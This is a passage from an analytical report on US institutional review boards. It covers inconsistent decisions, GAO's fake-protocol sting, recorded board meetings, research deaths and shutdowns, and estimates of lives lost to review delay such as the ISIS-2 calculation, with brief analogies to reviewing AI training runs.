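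Progress on the rest has been slow. In December 2025 OHRP was still developing a new way to choose which boards to inspect. It was also still waiting for its leadership to review a new registration form that should produce better protocol counts. The health department told GAO that staff cuts at the office were delaying both.

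## Test submissions and observed board meetings

Official records show what a board decided but not whether the decision was right. One way to help assess that is to give the same study to many boards and compare their responses. For years this happened without planning, because a study at 40 hospitals usually went to 40 boards.

### The same study at many boards

For *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* (2003), McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues surveyed the 42 centres taking part in a genetic study of cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. Thirty-one replied and sent in their boards' letters and consent forms. The boards rated the risk of the same study anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review and 24 full review. Some wanted one consent form and others as many as four. Ten did not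 require agreement from the children in the study, known as assent.

Boards differed even more over a low-risk study of primary care at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, described in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006). One site exempted the study from review, although it did not qualify for exemption. Ten gave it expedited review, 31 gave it full review, and one refused it as too risky. About three-quarters of the sites made the team resubmit at least once, mostly over the wording of the consent form. Only 12 percent asked for any change of substance or procedure. Twelve sites requested changes that, in the team's view, would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them insisted. Green and colleagues had to satisfy these boards themselves, so they are not neutral judges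 of which demands were pointless.

Boards don't always disagree this much. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes a study of ways to improve hospital care that all 14 hospitals approved without changing the protocol or the consent form, 13 of them after doing their own review. But IFP cites a review of 52 studies that found wide variation between boards, even on identical protocols. Published cases may exaggerate the problem, since a researcher whose study is easily approved by 40 boards has little reason to publish an article about it.

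A single IRB removes disagreement between boards, but it can still be wrong. If one site had decided for all 43 clinics in the veterans' study, the site that refused the study would have stopped it everywhere, and the site that exempted it would have left it with no board review.

### When a disagreement means that someone is wrong

Two boards can reach different decisions and both be reasonable. One board might want cystic fibrosis patients to sign separate forms for giving blood and for storing their DNA, while another accepts a single form. Either approach could inform the patients well. Neither board need be mistaken if one chooses expedited review and the other full review, because a board may send a minimal-risk study to a full meeting.

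Risk ratings leave less room for reasonable disagreement, because the Common Rule defines minimal risk by comparison with daily life and routine examinations. If one board rates a study's risk as minimal and another rates the same risk as high, at least one of them is wrong, though the ratings alone don't show which. Even if all 31 boards agreed, they could all have overlooked the same danger.

The clearest evidence of error comes from *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (Shah, Whittle and colleagues, 2004). In 2002 they telephoned the chairs of 188 boards and asked them to rate the risk of procedures done on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. These ratings matter because a board cannot approve a study that offers children no direct benefit if the risk is more than a "minor increase" over minimal.

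One question described a single dose of an antibiotic with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing the child and no other side effects. Seven percent of the chairs called this minimal risk, 30 percent a minor increase, and 59 percent more than a minor increase. Because the question gave the exact risk, the chairs could not have been disagreeing about how dangerous the drug was.

Shah and colleagues estimate that a child's risk of dying in one car trip across town at rush hour is also about 1 in 100,000. By that comparison the risk was minimal, and about nine in ten chairs rated it too high. The definition of minimal risk covers only how likely and how severe the harm is, and the rules deal with benefits separately. The rating therefore shouldn't change because parents drive their children around for a reason, while a healthy child gains nothing from the drug. The gap between the 30 percent and the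 59 percent is easier to excuse, because the rules never define a minor increase.

Other mistakes could lead a board to approve risky studies that the rules forbid. One chair in ten counted payment to the children as a direct benefit, contrary to the government's guidebook for IRBs.

These were quick answers from individuals over the telephone, and a full board with the protocol in front of it might have done better. Shah and colleagues suggest that the answers may have varied partly because there was little data on the risks of research procedures and of children's daily lives. Experts judging an AI training run would presumably also have little data on risk.

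*Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* defends some inconsistency by comparing ethics review with criminal sentencing. A fixed procedure produces consistent decisions but leaves out morally relevant facts. Discretion lets decision-makers consider those facts, but their decisions then vary more. This is a fair defence of boards that differ over assent or the number of consent forms, but a weak one of the chairs' answers about the antibiotic, since a simple table of everyday risks would probably have made those answers both more consistent and more accurate.

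### GAO's undercover test

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes how GAO tested three independent IRBs with a study that a careful board should have refused. GAO investigators posed as a medical device company that wanted to test a product to help women heal after surgery. The product was fictitious but matched several of the FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices, and the protocol was vague about parts of the study.

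One board, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, approved it, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Coast asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, and once it had one, its members voted unanimously for the study. The minutes describe the product as "probably very safe". Coast believed a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the product for sale, and so decided not to assess the risk further. A search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance. The protocol also mentioned animal safety tests, but Coast approved the study without seeing any results.

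The second board asked for those results. Its manager later told GAO that she had worried about infection and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The third board wanted the surgeon's diagram of the incisions and asked about the timing and location of the tests. One of its members said nothing in the protocol showed the product was safe to implant, and that the board had voted unanimously to reject the protocol. The member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". GAO's investigators lacked the expertise to answer either board's questions, so they withdrew the protocol from both.

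GAO did not check whether the product would have caused the harms the two boards feared. But Coast's decision was still a clear error, because Coast had no good evidence that the product was safe.

According to Relias Media, the FDA found that Coast had broken several rules and had not reviewed the study thoroughly enough to approve it. Coast called the test illegal and unnecessary, but it stopped taking new studies and promised a new chair, new members and new procedures. In a statement quoted in ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*, it also admitted that it had been wrong to think its members' professional credentials were protection enough. In April 2009 it announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies. Coast had approved trials for major drug companies, and more than 70 assurances on the health department's website named it.

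One failure in three is weak evidence of how often boards fail. GAO picked these three because they asked for less initial paperwork than other independent boards, and none was accredited. Felix Khin-Maung-Gyi, who ran another independent board, told Relias Media that the test had found "one bad apple" in a system that was working. His board was taking over some of Coast's studies. Marjorie Speers, who headed an organisation that accredits research institutions and boards, thought some hospital and university boards could have made the same mistake. GAO tested none of those, so its results cannot settle the disagreement.

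None of the three boards questioned the lead researcher's invented career history or forged medical licence. Boards mostly work from what researchers tell them, so it may be unrealistic to expect them to detect a determined fraud. Two of the three still stopped the study by asking for evidence that the product was safe.

GAO also invented an IRB. The health department registered it and then approved an assurance in which the fictitious device company named it as the reviewing board. A real company asked this board to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery, and GAO declined the request. Health department officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information in registrations and assurance applications was true, and that the assurance process did not meaningfully protect against manipulation. This matters for the veto because the Common Rule requires only the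 approval of "an IRB".

A similar test on a random sample of boards could show how often boards fail. GAO's 2023 recommendation, reproduced by the University of Pennsylvania, listed made-up protocols among the ways to measure how well boards work.

### What boards discuss, and what they leave out

A test submission shows the result of a review but little of how the members reached it. Learning that requires observing the meeting. For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 meetings between 2006 and 2009, in which boards at ten leading academic medical centres reviewed 104 protocols.

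The team first read each application to see which Common Rule requirements applied to the study and which of those the researcher had not adequately addressed. They then checked whether the board had raised those points. The table leaves out informed consent, which they counted for all 104 protocols.

| Requirement | Applications that did not deal with it adequately | Reviews in which the board never raised it |
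|---|---|---|
| Fair choice of subjects | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Risks reasonable in relation to benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring of data for signs of harm | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Risks kept as low as possible | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protection of vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |

By contrast, boards discussed informed consent in 98 percent of reviews, and in 88 percent they questioned it or asked for changes. This fits the older survey by Bell and colleagues, in which researchers who had changed something at a board's request had mostly changed the consent form.

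The most worrying row is the comparison of risks and benefits, which is the closest the Common Rule comes to requiring boards to decide whether a study should happen at all. In half of the 104 reviews, neither the application nor the board dealt with it properly. Charles Lidz, who led the research, said in *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* (2012) that boards often take a study's benefit for granted and find it very hard to judge whether the research will teach anyone anything. The sociologist Laura Stark (2007), in *Victims in Our Own Minds?*, goes further, arguing that boards cannot weigh risks against benefits because the two have no common unit. Even if she is right, the Common Rule still requires members to find the risks reasonable, and it is hard to see how they can do that without considering the benefits.

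A board may not discuss a point in its meeting because members considered it when they read the protocol beforehand, or because staff had already settled it. Lidz's team interviewed the staff about this earlier work but concluded that the committee itself should assess the requirements. The count also favors boards in one respect, since it includes subjects they raised but never resolved, as happened in two of the 65 reviews in which they discussed how to reduce risk.

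Lidz described the boards' discussions as thoughtful and serious but incomplete, and suggested that the chair keep a checklist. A checklist would help boards remember topics they would otherwise forget, but it can't ensure that they answer the question of benefit well.

The ten centres were also not a random sample. About half of the boards the team approached refused to take part. The four largest commercial boards turned down a similar request between 2015 and 2017, so there is no comparable evidence on the boards that review much of the country's drug research.

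### Precedent and persuasion

Stark spent a year observing three boards and interviewed most of their members, as well as a national sample of chairs. She found that boards rely on what she calls local precedents, rules of thumb drawn from their own earlier cases. A board that once had trouble with a study of prisoners, for example, might look for the same trouble in the next one. This keeps each board fairly consistent over time, but boards with different histories will read the same protocol differently.

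Stark also gave 18 boards the same hypothetical study of whether employers treat former convicts differently by race. Inside Higher Ed reported that their responses were "very different". Stark calls such decisions idiosyncratic rather than wrong. That seems right where the rules leave a choice open, but it is less convincing for decisions about risk, because a precedent can preserve a mistake as easily as a good judgement.

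In one meeting Stark observed, a researcher needed the board to stretch the rules to let her recruit the people she wanted to study. A psychologist on the board urged his colleagues to agree, partly because he knew her to be "very conscientious". The chair accepted that the government might reprimand the board. Stark presents this as a good use of discretion, and perhaps it was, but a board that relies on a colleague's reputation will also have trouble noticing when that reputation is undeserved. Speers had a similar worry about hospital boards, which she said generally assume that their institution's own researchers are qualified.

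Boards also look for signs of a researcher's character in the application. Stark found that members treated spelling mistakes as a clue that the researcher might be careless with something more important, such as a dose. She gives no evidence on whether researchers who make spelling mistakes run more dangerous trials.

At the meetings Stark observed, board members often arrived with serious disagreements, but their final votes were almost always unanimous. The strongest dissent she saw was an abstention. *The Curious Case of IRB Voting* (Stark, 2012) explains that members supported their opinions with facts, personal experience or professional experience, and that professional experience usually persuaded the others. Stark believes the agreement was genuine. The members could still all be wrong if the most persuasive one was, and the non-scientists whom the rules require may find it hard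 to prevail against a doctor's experience.

Six boards refused to let Stark observe them before three agreed. She describes those three as unusually open and better run than others she had come across, so other boards may argue less or give in sooner to a senior member.

The official record omits much of this process. In *Behind Closed Doors*, Stark (2011) compares what members said in meetings with what the boards later wrote down, and finds that the documents present the board as a single actor. A federal inspector who reads that a board approved a trial by ten votes to none cannot tell whether the members agreed from the start or one of them persuaded the other nine.

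## Case histories of deaths, shutdowns and halted studies

Lidz's team and Stark watched boards make decisions but did not follow the studies to see whether anyone was harmed. Case histories start with a death or a halted study and trace the decisions that led to it.

### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a partial form of OTC deficiency, a rare inherited disease in which the liver has trouble clearing ammonia from the blood. Diet and drugs generally controlled it, though it had put him in a coma nine months before he joined a University of Pennsylvania trial in September 1999. The trial tested a virus that carried a working copy of the faulty gene. The researchers had altered the virus so it could not multiply. They wanted to find a safe dose and did not expect the volunteers to benefit.

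The trial had passed more reviews than most. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* lists approvals from boards at Penn and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, from the FDA, and from the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), an NIH panel that had to approve gene transfer studies at the time. Some RAC members questioned the trial's safety, but the panel approved it 12 to 1, with four abstentions. One reviewer would have preferred to treat children with the life-threatening form of the disease and to infuse the virus into a vein instead of the liver's artery. The researchers agreed to change the route, then changed it back when the FDA asked them to, and nobody told the RAC.

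The researchers had first planned to enrol dying newborns. They switched to adults with mild disease partly because adults could consent for themselves, while the parents of a dying baby might be less able to decide freely. But the adults had more to lose. Steinbrook thinks either choice was defensible.

The trial also raised concerns about financial conflicts of interest. James Wilson, who directed Penn's gene therapy institute and had helped design the trial, owned 30 percent of the company Genovo together with close family. Genovo gave the institute more than $4 million a year, and Penn also owned a small share of the company. A university committee let Wilson keep his stock without voting rights. The draft minutes of one of its meetings included a question about how Wilson and Penn could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final minutes did not.

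On 13 September Gelsinger became the second volunteer to receive the highest dose. He died four days later of a massive immune reaction to the virus.

Investigators found that, after the approvals, Gelsinger was given the infusion even though his liver was not working well enough that day for him to qualify. They also found that earlier volunteers had had liver reactions severe enough that the protocol required a pause, but the researchers continued and did not immediately tell the FDA. Monkeys given much higher doses had developed liver failure, and some had died. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, the FDA received the report of two monkey deaths in late October 1999, nearly a year after the animal study ended and about six weeks after Gelsinger died.

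The FDA also accused Wilson of failing to give Penn's board accurate safety reports and to inform it fully of changes to the research. Wilson contested many of the allegations. If the FDA was right, the board had the power to stop the trial but lacked information that might have led it to do so.

Penn maintained that the death was not foreseeable. Monkeys given a dose like Gelsinger's had only minor liver damage, which lends this some support. But the researchers had agreed in advance to pause if volunteers' livers reacted badly, and they did not pause when this happened. A pause might not have saved him, because the earlier volunteers had recovered and none had shown the confusion and jaundice that came first in his case.

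### Ellen Roche

Ellen Roche was a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician who volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins, according to PBS's *Research Halt*. The researchers wanted to know how deep breaths relax the airways and had volunteers inhale the chemical hexamethonium. Roche died on 2 June 2001, about a month after inhaling it.

In a letter to Hopkins, OHRP (2001) found that neither the researchers nor the board had obtained already published articles linking hexamethonium to lung damage, although a routine search of MEDLINE, an index of medical articles, would have found them. The board had not asked how the inhaled chemical affected animals. It learned only after Roche was in hospital that the supplier's label restricted hexamethonium to laboratory use. The consent form called the chemical a "medication" and did not mention possible lung damage.

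Roche was the third person to inhale the chemical. The first had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days, but the researchers did not promptly report this and gave it to others before the symptoms had cleared. Hopkins's own investigation concluded that the experiment had most likely killed Roche and that the board should not have approved the consent form.

The Common Rule required discussion at a full meeting, and there had been none. OHRP found that this was normal at Hopkins, where a subcommittee looked at studies beforehand and most then passed without anyone presenting them to the full board. At the School of Medicine, minutes did not yet exist for 18 of the last 21 meetings. Yet OHRP described the boards' members as sincere and dedicated, and thought they had too many studies to review.

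Hopkins disagreed, arguing that the subcommittee made sure someone identified every relevant issue before the meeting. In its reply, OHRP (2001) said that the subcommittee had in effect replaced the full board. It also admitted that Hopkins's written procedures and an earlier report had not revealed the problem. OHRP's staff discovered it only by spending three days at Hopkins, interviewing members and listening to recordings of meetings. One of the FDA's lighter inspections could easily have missed it.

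Even a full discussion might not have saved Roche if nobody taking part had searched the literature. But asking for animal data is an obvious step, and one of the boards in GAO's undercover test did so.

### The shutdowns of 1998 to 2001

On 19 July 2001 OHRP suspended Hopkins's assurance, which stopped nearly all its federally supported research on people. PBS put the total at 2,400 experiments involving 15,000 people. Three days later OHRP restored the assurance with conditions. Studies that a board had properly reviewed in the past year could resume, and the rest had to wait for a proper review.

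OPRR, directed by Gary Ellis, had been suspending research since 1998. OHRP replaced it a year before Roche, a volunteer in the Hopkins asthma study, died. HHS's *New Office for Human Research Protections Created, Dr. Greg Koski Named Director* (2000) announced the change on 6 June 2000. In a popular but mistaken version of this history, Ellis shut down Hopkins after Roche's death and then acted against other universities.

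The earlier shutdowns followed a June 1998 warning from the health department's inspector general that boards were overloaded and federal oversight was weak. According to the inspector general, OPRR had visited one institution in the 14 months before that report, and the surge in visits came afterwards.

| Date | Institution | Who acted | What stopped | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | Veterans' hospitals in Los Angeles | OPRR, then the Department of Veterans Affairs | The whole research programme | Problems with consent and board procedure, first found after a 1993 complaint |
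| May 1999 | Duke University Medical Center | OPRR | New enrolment, and studies that did not benefit patients, for four days | Slow repairs after a routine inspection |
| January 2000 | Penn's gene therapy institute | FDA | All the institute's clinical trials | Gelsinger's death |
| July 2001 | Johns Hopkins | OHRP | Most federally supported research, with a partial restart after three days | Roche's death |

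The Los Angeles case began with a complaint about consent forms for schizophrenia research. Puglisi (1999), in *Testimony on Suspension of Medical Research*, told Congress that the forms left out foreseeable risks. In 1994 OPRR told the hospital to set up a separate board to monitor psychiatric studies in which a patient's own doctor was also the researcher. Four years later the hospital still could not show that it had done so. OPRR also read the minutes of nine board meetings from 1998 and found that the board had approved research without a valid quorum at seven of them.

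OPRR withdrew the hospitals' assurance but stopped only new enrolment in studies that the health department supported. Patients already in those studies could stay if that was best for them. The veterans' department's under secretary for health went further and suspended the entire research programme, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Financial and Administrative Controls in the Research Program* (2000).

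A rare random visit in December 1998 revealed Duke's problems. The Cancer Letter's *NIH Orders Duke Medical Center To Stop Enrollment In Human Research Studies* (1999) reports that OPRR listed 22 deficiencies or concerns, including that two officials from the office that handled Duke's grants were voting members of the board. Duke reported on 1 February that it had removed them, but OPRR found that both had voted at a meeting that same day. Without them the meeting had no quorum, so its approvals were invalid.

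OPRR stopped enrolment on 10 May. Duke said that nobody had been harmed and called the problems administrative. The shutdown itself affected patients. In the Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999), cardiologist James Jollis described sending home a patient with chest pains on the first day of an experimental therapy. Within four days Duke produced a plan that satisfied OPRR, after failing to do so for five months. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rescinds Suspension of Research at Duke* reported that 274 studies still remained on hold until a board could review them again.

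There is disagreement about whether these failings were serious enough to justify stopping research. IFP argues that inspections in this period focused largely on small departures from procedure, while the inspector general thought the deficiencies directly affected subjects' rights and safety. A missing quorum is more than a clerical error because it means the board never validly approved the study. At Hopkins, too, discussions were missing as well as minutes. But nobody linked the procedural failings at Duke to an injured patient, and stopping most of a medical center's research is a blunt way to make it hire staff and appoint a second board.

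The penalties also didn't match the harm. Duke had to halt most of its research for several days over poor procedure, but neither the FDA nor OPRR tried to halt all research at Penn, where Gelsinger had died. A university president comparing the two could reasonably conclude that good records mattered at least as much as safe trials.

By 2001 federal officials had restricted or suspended assurances at nearly a dozen academic institutions, according to the National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). Universities responded by spending more. Steinbrook reports that the office that staffs Penn's review boards grew from 5 full-time employees to 23 between 1998 and 2005, and that Duke and Hopkins also added boards. Attendance at the annual meeting of the main professional association for research ethics rose from about 900 to 1,300 in one year.

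IFP, drawing on the sociologist Sarah Babb, argues that these new professionals had more reason to avoid federal penalties than to help good research start quickly. That seems plausible, since a compliance officer may lose their job over a suspended assurance but not over a trial that starts late. But the hiring alone doesn't prove it. Duke had been using one board for about 2,000 studies, so OPRR had good reason to tell it to hire more staff.

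### The Michigan checklist

Excessive caution does the most harm when a study carries almost no risk. Peter Pronovost, a critical care doctor at Johns Hopkins, worked with Michigan hospitals to reduce infections from the catheters that doctors place in patients' veins. Staff in intensive care units followed a checklist of proven steps, such as washing their hands and removing catheters patients no longer needed. O'Reilly (2008) reports that more than 100 units cut their average infection rate by 66 percent. The results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2006.

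Hopkins's board had treated the project as exempt from review. Then someone complained to OHRP, according to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*. OHRP issued its first findings in July (OHRP, 2007), and in a second letter in November it demanded a report on the project's IRB review. The hospitals had to stop collecting data for the study, and each needed a board's approval to resume.

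OHRP based its case on the definition of research. In a statement quoted in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*, it said the study was meant to find out whether the checklist reduced infections. Hopkins wanted knowledge that other hospitals could use, which made the study research under the Common Rule. The subjects were patients, many of them too ill to be asked for consent.

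Doctors replied that the rule made it harder to check whether safe, ordinary care was working. One physician told Carroll, a medical journalist, that Hopkins had the resources to get the approvals but a trainee on a six-month rotation did not. Approval might take a month, and the trainee might then need consent from every patient, doctor and nurse involved.

OHRP closed the case in February 2008. OHRP's director, Ivor Pritchard, explained in The Hospitalist's *Boost QI Research* that the checklist was now standard practice in Michigan, so using it was no longer an experiment on patients. Hopkins was also receiving only infection figures that did not identify anyone. In a letter to the Michigan hospital association, OHRP's Borror (2008) added that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent.

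That concession weakens the more dramatic claims on both sides. If Hopkins had followed the rules from the start, it could probably have got its part of the study approved quickly, without asking unconscious patients for consent. But such a light review would have added little protection, so it is hard to see what patients gained from the months of dispute.

The study's main results had been public for seven months when OHRP issued its first findings, and OHRP's order covered data collection, not hand washing. Some accounts nonetheless say that OHRP stopped the study halfway and that patients died as a result. Showing that the halt killed anyone would require evidence that it led hospitals to use the checklist less, or hospitals elsewhere to adopt it later. The halt may have done more damage to later projects, though American Medical News (2008) saw the outcome as a sign that OHRP was willing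 to reconsider how it treated such low-risk work.

### SUPPORT

The SUPPORT trial led to a harder dispute, because its subjects could die. Very premature babies often need extra oxygen, but too much can damage their eyes, and too little can damage their brains or kill them. When the trial began in 2005, doctors commonly kept these babies' blood oxygen saturation between 85 and 95 percent, without knowing which part of that range was best. The researchers randomly assigned about 1,300 babies to a target of either 85 to 89 percent or 91 to 95 percent.

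In the results, published in 2010, severe eye disease affected 8.6 percent of survivors in the lower-oxygen group and 17.9 percent in the higher-oxygen group. But 19.9 percent of the lower-oxygen group died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2 percent of the higher-oxygen group.

In March 2013 OHRP told the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the lead site, that its consent form had not adequately described the foreseeable risks of blindness, brain damage and death. Outside the trial, a doctor would have chosen each baby's oxygen level, perhaps near the middle of the range, but the researchers randomly assigned each baby to the low or high end. OHRP also pointed out that the researchers were measuring deaths and eye disease because oxygen levels might affect both.

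The researchers and the leaders of NIH, which funded the trial, replied that both targets fell within ordinary care. They said no good evidence had existed beforehand that the lower target would increase deaths. They also noted that babies in both groups had died less often than eligible babies who were not enrolled. That comparison is weak because the enrolled babies may have been healthier to begin with.

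OHRP had the better argument about the consent form. Most parents would want to know that a study might affect their baby's chance of survival, even if nobody could say in which direction. That doesn't mean the trial was more dangerous than ordinary care, or that the boards should have refused it. A few more sentences in the form would have answered the objection. Boards discuss consent forms more than anything else, yet those at many hospitals approved forms with this gap.

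OHRP objected long after the babies had left the trial, so its finding could not protect them or delay the results. In June 2013, after researchers protested, OHRP put enforcement on hold while it wrote new guidance, but it did not withdraw its criticism.

### Harms that leave no case

The investigations at Penn and Hopkins showed how a study can pass review and still kill someone, but they can't show how often that happens. Penn had more than 3,900 studies under way in 2000, and investigators looked hardest at the one in which someone was known to have died.

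Even deaths in a study can go unreported. After Gelsinger died, NIH and the FDA reminded gene transfer researchers that they had to report serious harms. Steinbrook says NIH soon received nearly 700 reports, including some of deaths that occurred before Gelsinger's.

Prevented deaths are even harder to find. Suppose the Hopkins board had searched MEDLINE, read about the lung damage and refused the study. Roche would have kept working in her laboratory, and neither she nor the board would have known that the refusal saved her life. The researchers might have complained that a timid committee had blocked a useful study of asthma. They could even have tested the chemical on two volunteers somewhere else, seen both survive, as the first two did at Hopkins, and concluded that the board was wrong.

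William Raub, a health department official, told Congress in May 2000 that harm to research subjects was rare, and credited the boards' good judgement and the researchers' integrity. Raub may have been right, but known harms would also be rare if researchers often failed to report what went wrong.

Overcautious review also causes deaths, though they are harder to see. IFP uses "invisible graveyard" for patients who die because a treatment reaches them too late. Nobody can name these patients, but once a delayed trial shows how many lives a treatment saves, researchers can estimate how many people died for lack of it during the delay.

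## Measured delay and estimates of the lives it costs

An estimate of the lives lost to IRB delay depends on how long review held up a trial and how many patients the treatment would have saved in that time. The delay is much better documented than the deaths, which critics of IRBs have to model.

### How long review takes

The measured length of a review depends on whether it includes the time an application spends back with the researchers. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports that applications in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in ethics review in 2012. The committee had the application for 45 of those days, and the researchers had it for the other 32, presumably to make changes the committee wanted.

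Review by the board can also be a small share of the wait. For the study of hospital care that 14 hospitals approved unchanged, *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* reports an average of 14 days from submission to approval. The hospitals took 45 days to submit the study and another 30 to start it once it was approved. Approval was slower for the projects in *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects*, which returned genetic results to patients. It took a mean of 39 working days, with a range of 11 to 90, after an average of 100 days of preparation. The fastest site had spent years discussing its plans with the board's leaders and others, so its quick approval is a little misleading.

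IFP compared review times at a veterans' medical center between 2009 and 2011 with those of BRANY, an independent board that four New York medical centers founded in 1998 because their own boards were often too slow. A full board review takes longer than an expedited or exempt one, so IFP compared each type separately. IFP found that BRANY was faster overall and that review times within the veterans' center varied widely. But the comparison covers only one hospital and one board, and IFP based its view that the hospital was typical on informal conversations with academics. Drug companies may also send an independent board more polished protocols than a university board usually gets.

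The longest delay IFP found was two and a half years, for researchers who wanted to study a rare disease using samples already stored in a biobank. Their university discouraged them from writing their own application and sent them to a writer it employed. The first draft took six months, followed by a series of contradictory edits that all went through the same writer. IFP later described the study anonymously to an independent board, which thought the study would almost certainly be exempt and that it could have handled the application in about seven days for $1,105. Nobody seems to have had a real ethical objection. Much of the delay came from how the university prepared applications, and IFP was looking for problems when it found the case, so it is a poor guide to the usual wait.

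IFP also cites a review of 52 studies, *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011), to support its view that boards impose substantial burdens without clear gains in protection. Silberman and Kahn drew a narrower conclusion, singling out research at many centers, where several local boards review the same study, as the one case in which board review is likely to be burdensome. They also noted that no one systematically collects national evidence on how board review affects research.

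Some delays that critics blame on boards have other causes. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the federal plan to speed up clinical trials, cites up to 13 months of extra delay before the first patient enrols, but that figure covers contract negotiations as well as IRB approval. Ethics approval was fairly straightforward for two of the three British trials described in *Bureaucracy stifles medical research in Britain*. Getting permission from the National Health Service was complex, and the process differed from site to site.

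Other delays are a board's own fault but easy to fix. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* describes a committee that took a median of 53 days to review large commercial trials, longer than its institution's other committees. It was repeating the scientific review of studies the FDA had already examined. After the institution gave the committee's chair more training and figures on the committee's performance, its review times matched the others'.

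In 2026 researchers were still arguing about whether review delays trials. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a commentary, blamed slow ethics review for keeping treatments from dying patients. Tsan, a critic, replied that there was no evidence of IRBs delaying trials. *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* cites a study in which a median of 216 days passed between the kickoff call and a central board's approval. In another study, 784 days passed between the first submission to a regulator and the opening of a stroke trial site. Both intervals probably include a lot of work unrelated to board review. Tsan's claim is still too strong, because a drug trial that is otherwise ready to start has to wait for its board.

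### The ISIS-2 calculation

The best-known estimate of lives lost comes from ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments that enrolled about 17,200 patients in 16 countries between 1985 and 1987. Patients received streptokinase (a drug that dissolves blood clots), aspirin, both, or neither. Streptokinase and aspirin together cut deaths from heart and blood vessel disease over the next five weeks by 42 percent.

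British doctors could obtain consent just by mentioning that the patient would be taking part in research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form during a heart attack. Britain enrolled about 6,000 patients and the United States 400. Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, blamed the American consent requirements for the difference. He and his colleagues concluded that the resulting delay had caused at least a few thousand unnecessary deaths worldwide.

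Simon Whitney and the legal scholar Carl Schneider turned this argument into a general method in 2011:

*Deaths from delay = deaths the treatment avoids per month × months of delay × extra share of patients who get the treatment*

The estimate for ISIS-2 starts with 19,633 eligible American patients a month. The treatment lowered the death rate by 5.6 percentage points, so giving it to all of them would prevent about 1,100 deaths a month. The estimate assumes that the consent rules delayed the trial by eight months and that the trial led doctors to treat an extra 75 percent of eligible patients. Hunter gives the result as 6,538 deaths, though the rounded inputs multiply to about 6,600.

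Doctors take years to adopt a new treatment, but if the trial had finished eight months earlier, they would presumably have reached each stage of adoption eight months earlier too. Over the whole period, the extra patients treated would equal the number treated in eight months at the final level of use, so slow adoption is not a reason to lower the 75 percent.

The table shows where each input came from and what happens to the total when only that input changes.

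| Input | Value | Where it came from | Plausible range | Resulting deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients per month | 19,633 | US hospital figures for 1987 and the share of patients eligible in 1994–96 | Not estimated | – |
| Fall in death rate | 5.6 points | The trial's results | 4.5 to 6.6 points | 5,300 to 7,800 |
| Delay | 8 months | A guess at how fast Americans could have enrolled | 6 to 20 months | 4,900 to 16,500 |
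| Extra share treated | 75% | Use of clot-dissolving drugs in 1998, minus use before the trial | 68 to 79% | 6,000 to 6,900 |

The fall in the death rate is the most reliable input, because a large randomised trial measured it. No such trial could measure what is lost by delaying an AI training run.

The delay is the weakest input and affects the total most. Whitney and Schneider got eight months by assuming that the United States, which enrolled 12 patients a month, could have matched Britain's 177. Collins had assumed six months. If Americans had enrolled at the British rate per head of population, the trial would have finished 20 months sooner. Nobody knows how many would have joined with a shorter form. American doctors may have had other reasons for enrolling so few patients. *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference*, which recounts the trial's history, describes a feeling that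 ISIS-2 might interest statisticians but not clinicians. Whitney and Schneider admit that they can't prove how much of the delay came from the consent rules.

The extra share treated is also less certain than its narrow range suggests. An Italian trial, GISSI, had found some benefit from streptokinase shortly before ISIS-2 was published. If GISSI or later evidence would have persuaded some doctors anyway, delaying ISIS-2 caused fewer deaths than estimated. But an editorial at the time called GISSI's results unclear and asked for more evidence. The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the United States, which makes the total too low.

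Even if the total is right, the eight-month delay behind it comes entirely from slow enrolment, not from waiting for a board's approval. Whitney and Schneider attribute the slow enrolment to the consent rules. Hunter argues that researchers should obtain informed consent whether or not a regulator requires it, so at least some of this delay, and perhaps most of it, shouldn't be attributed to regulation.

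Hunter is right that the doctors owed their patients an explanation, but the explanation didn't have to be 1,750 words long. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed Whitney's book about IRBs on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment with three consent forms for a hypothetical procedure. People who read a short form listing only the major risks scored twice as high on a comprehension test as people who read the longer one. If that also holds for patients in an emergency, a shorter form would have informed them better, and more of them would probably have enrolled. The boards can fairly be criticized for the part of the delay caused by requiring an unnecessarily long form, but nobody has estimated how large that part was.

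### From one trial to a national total

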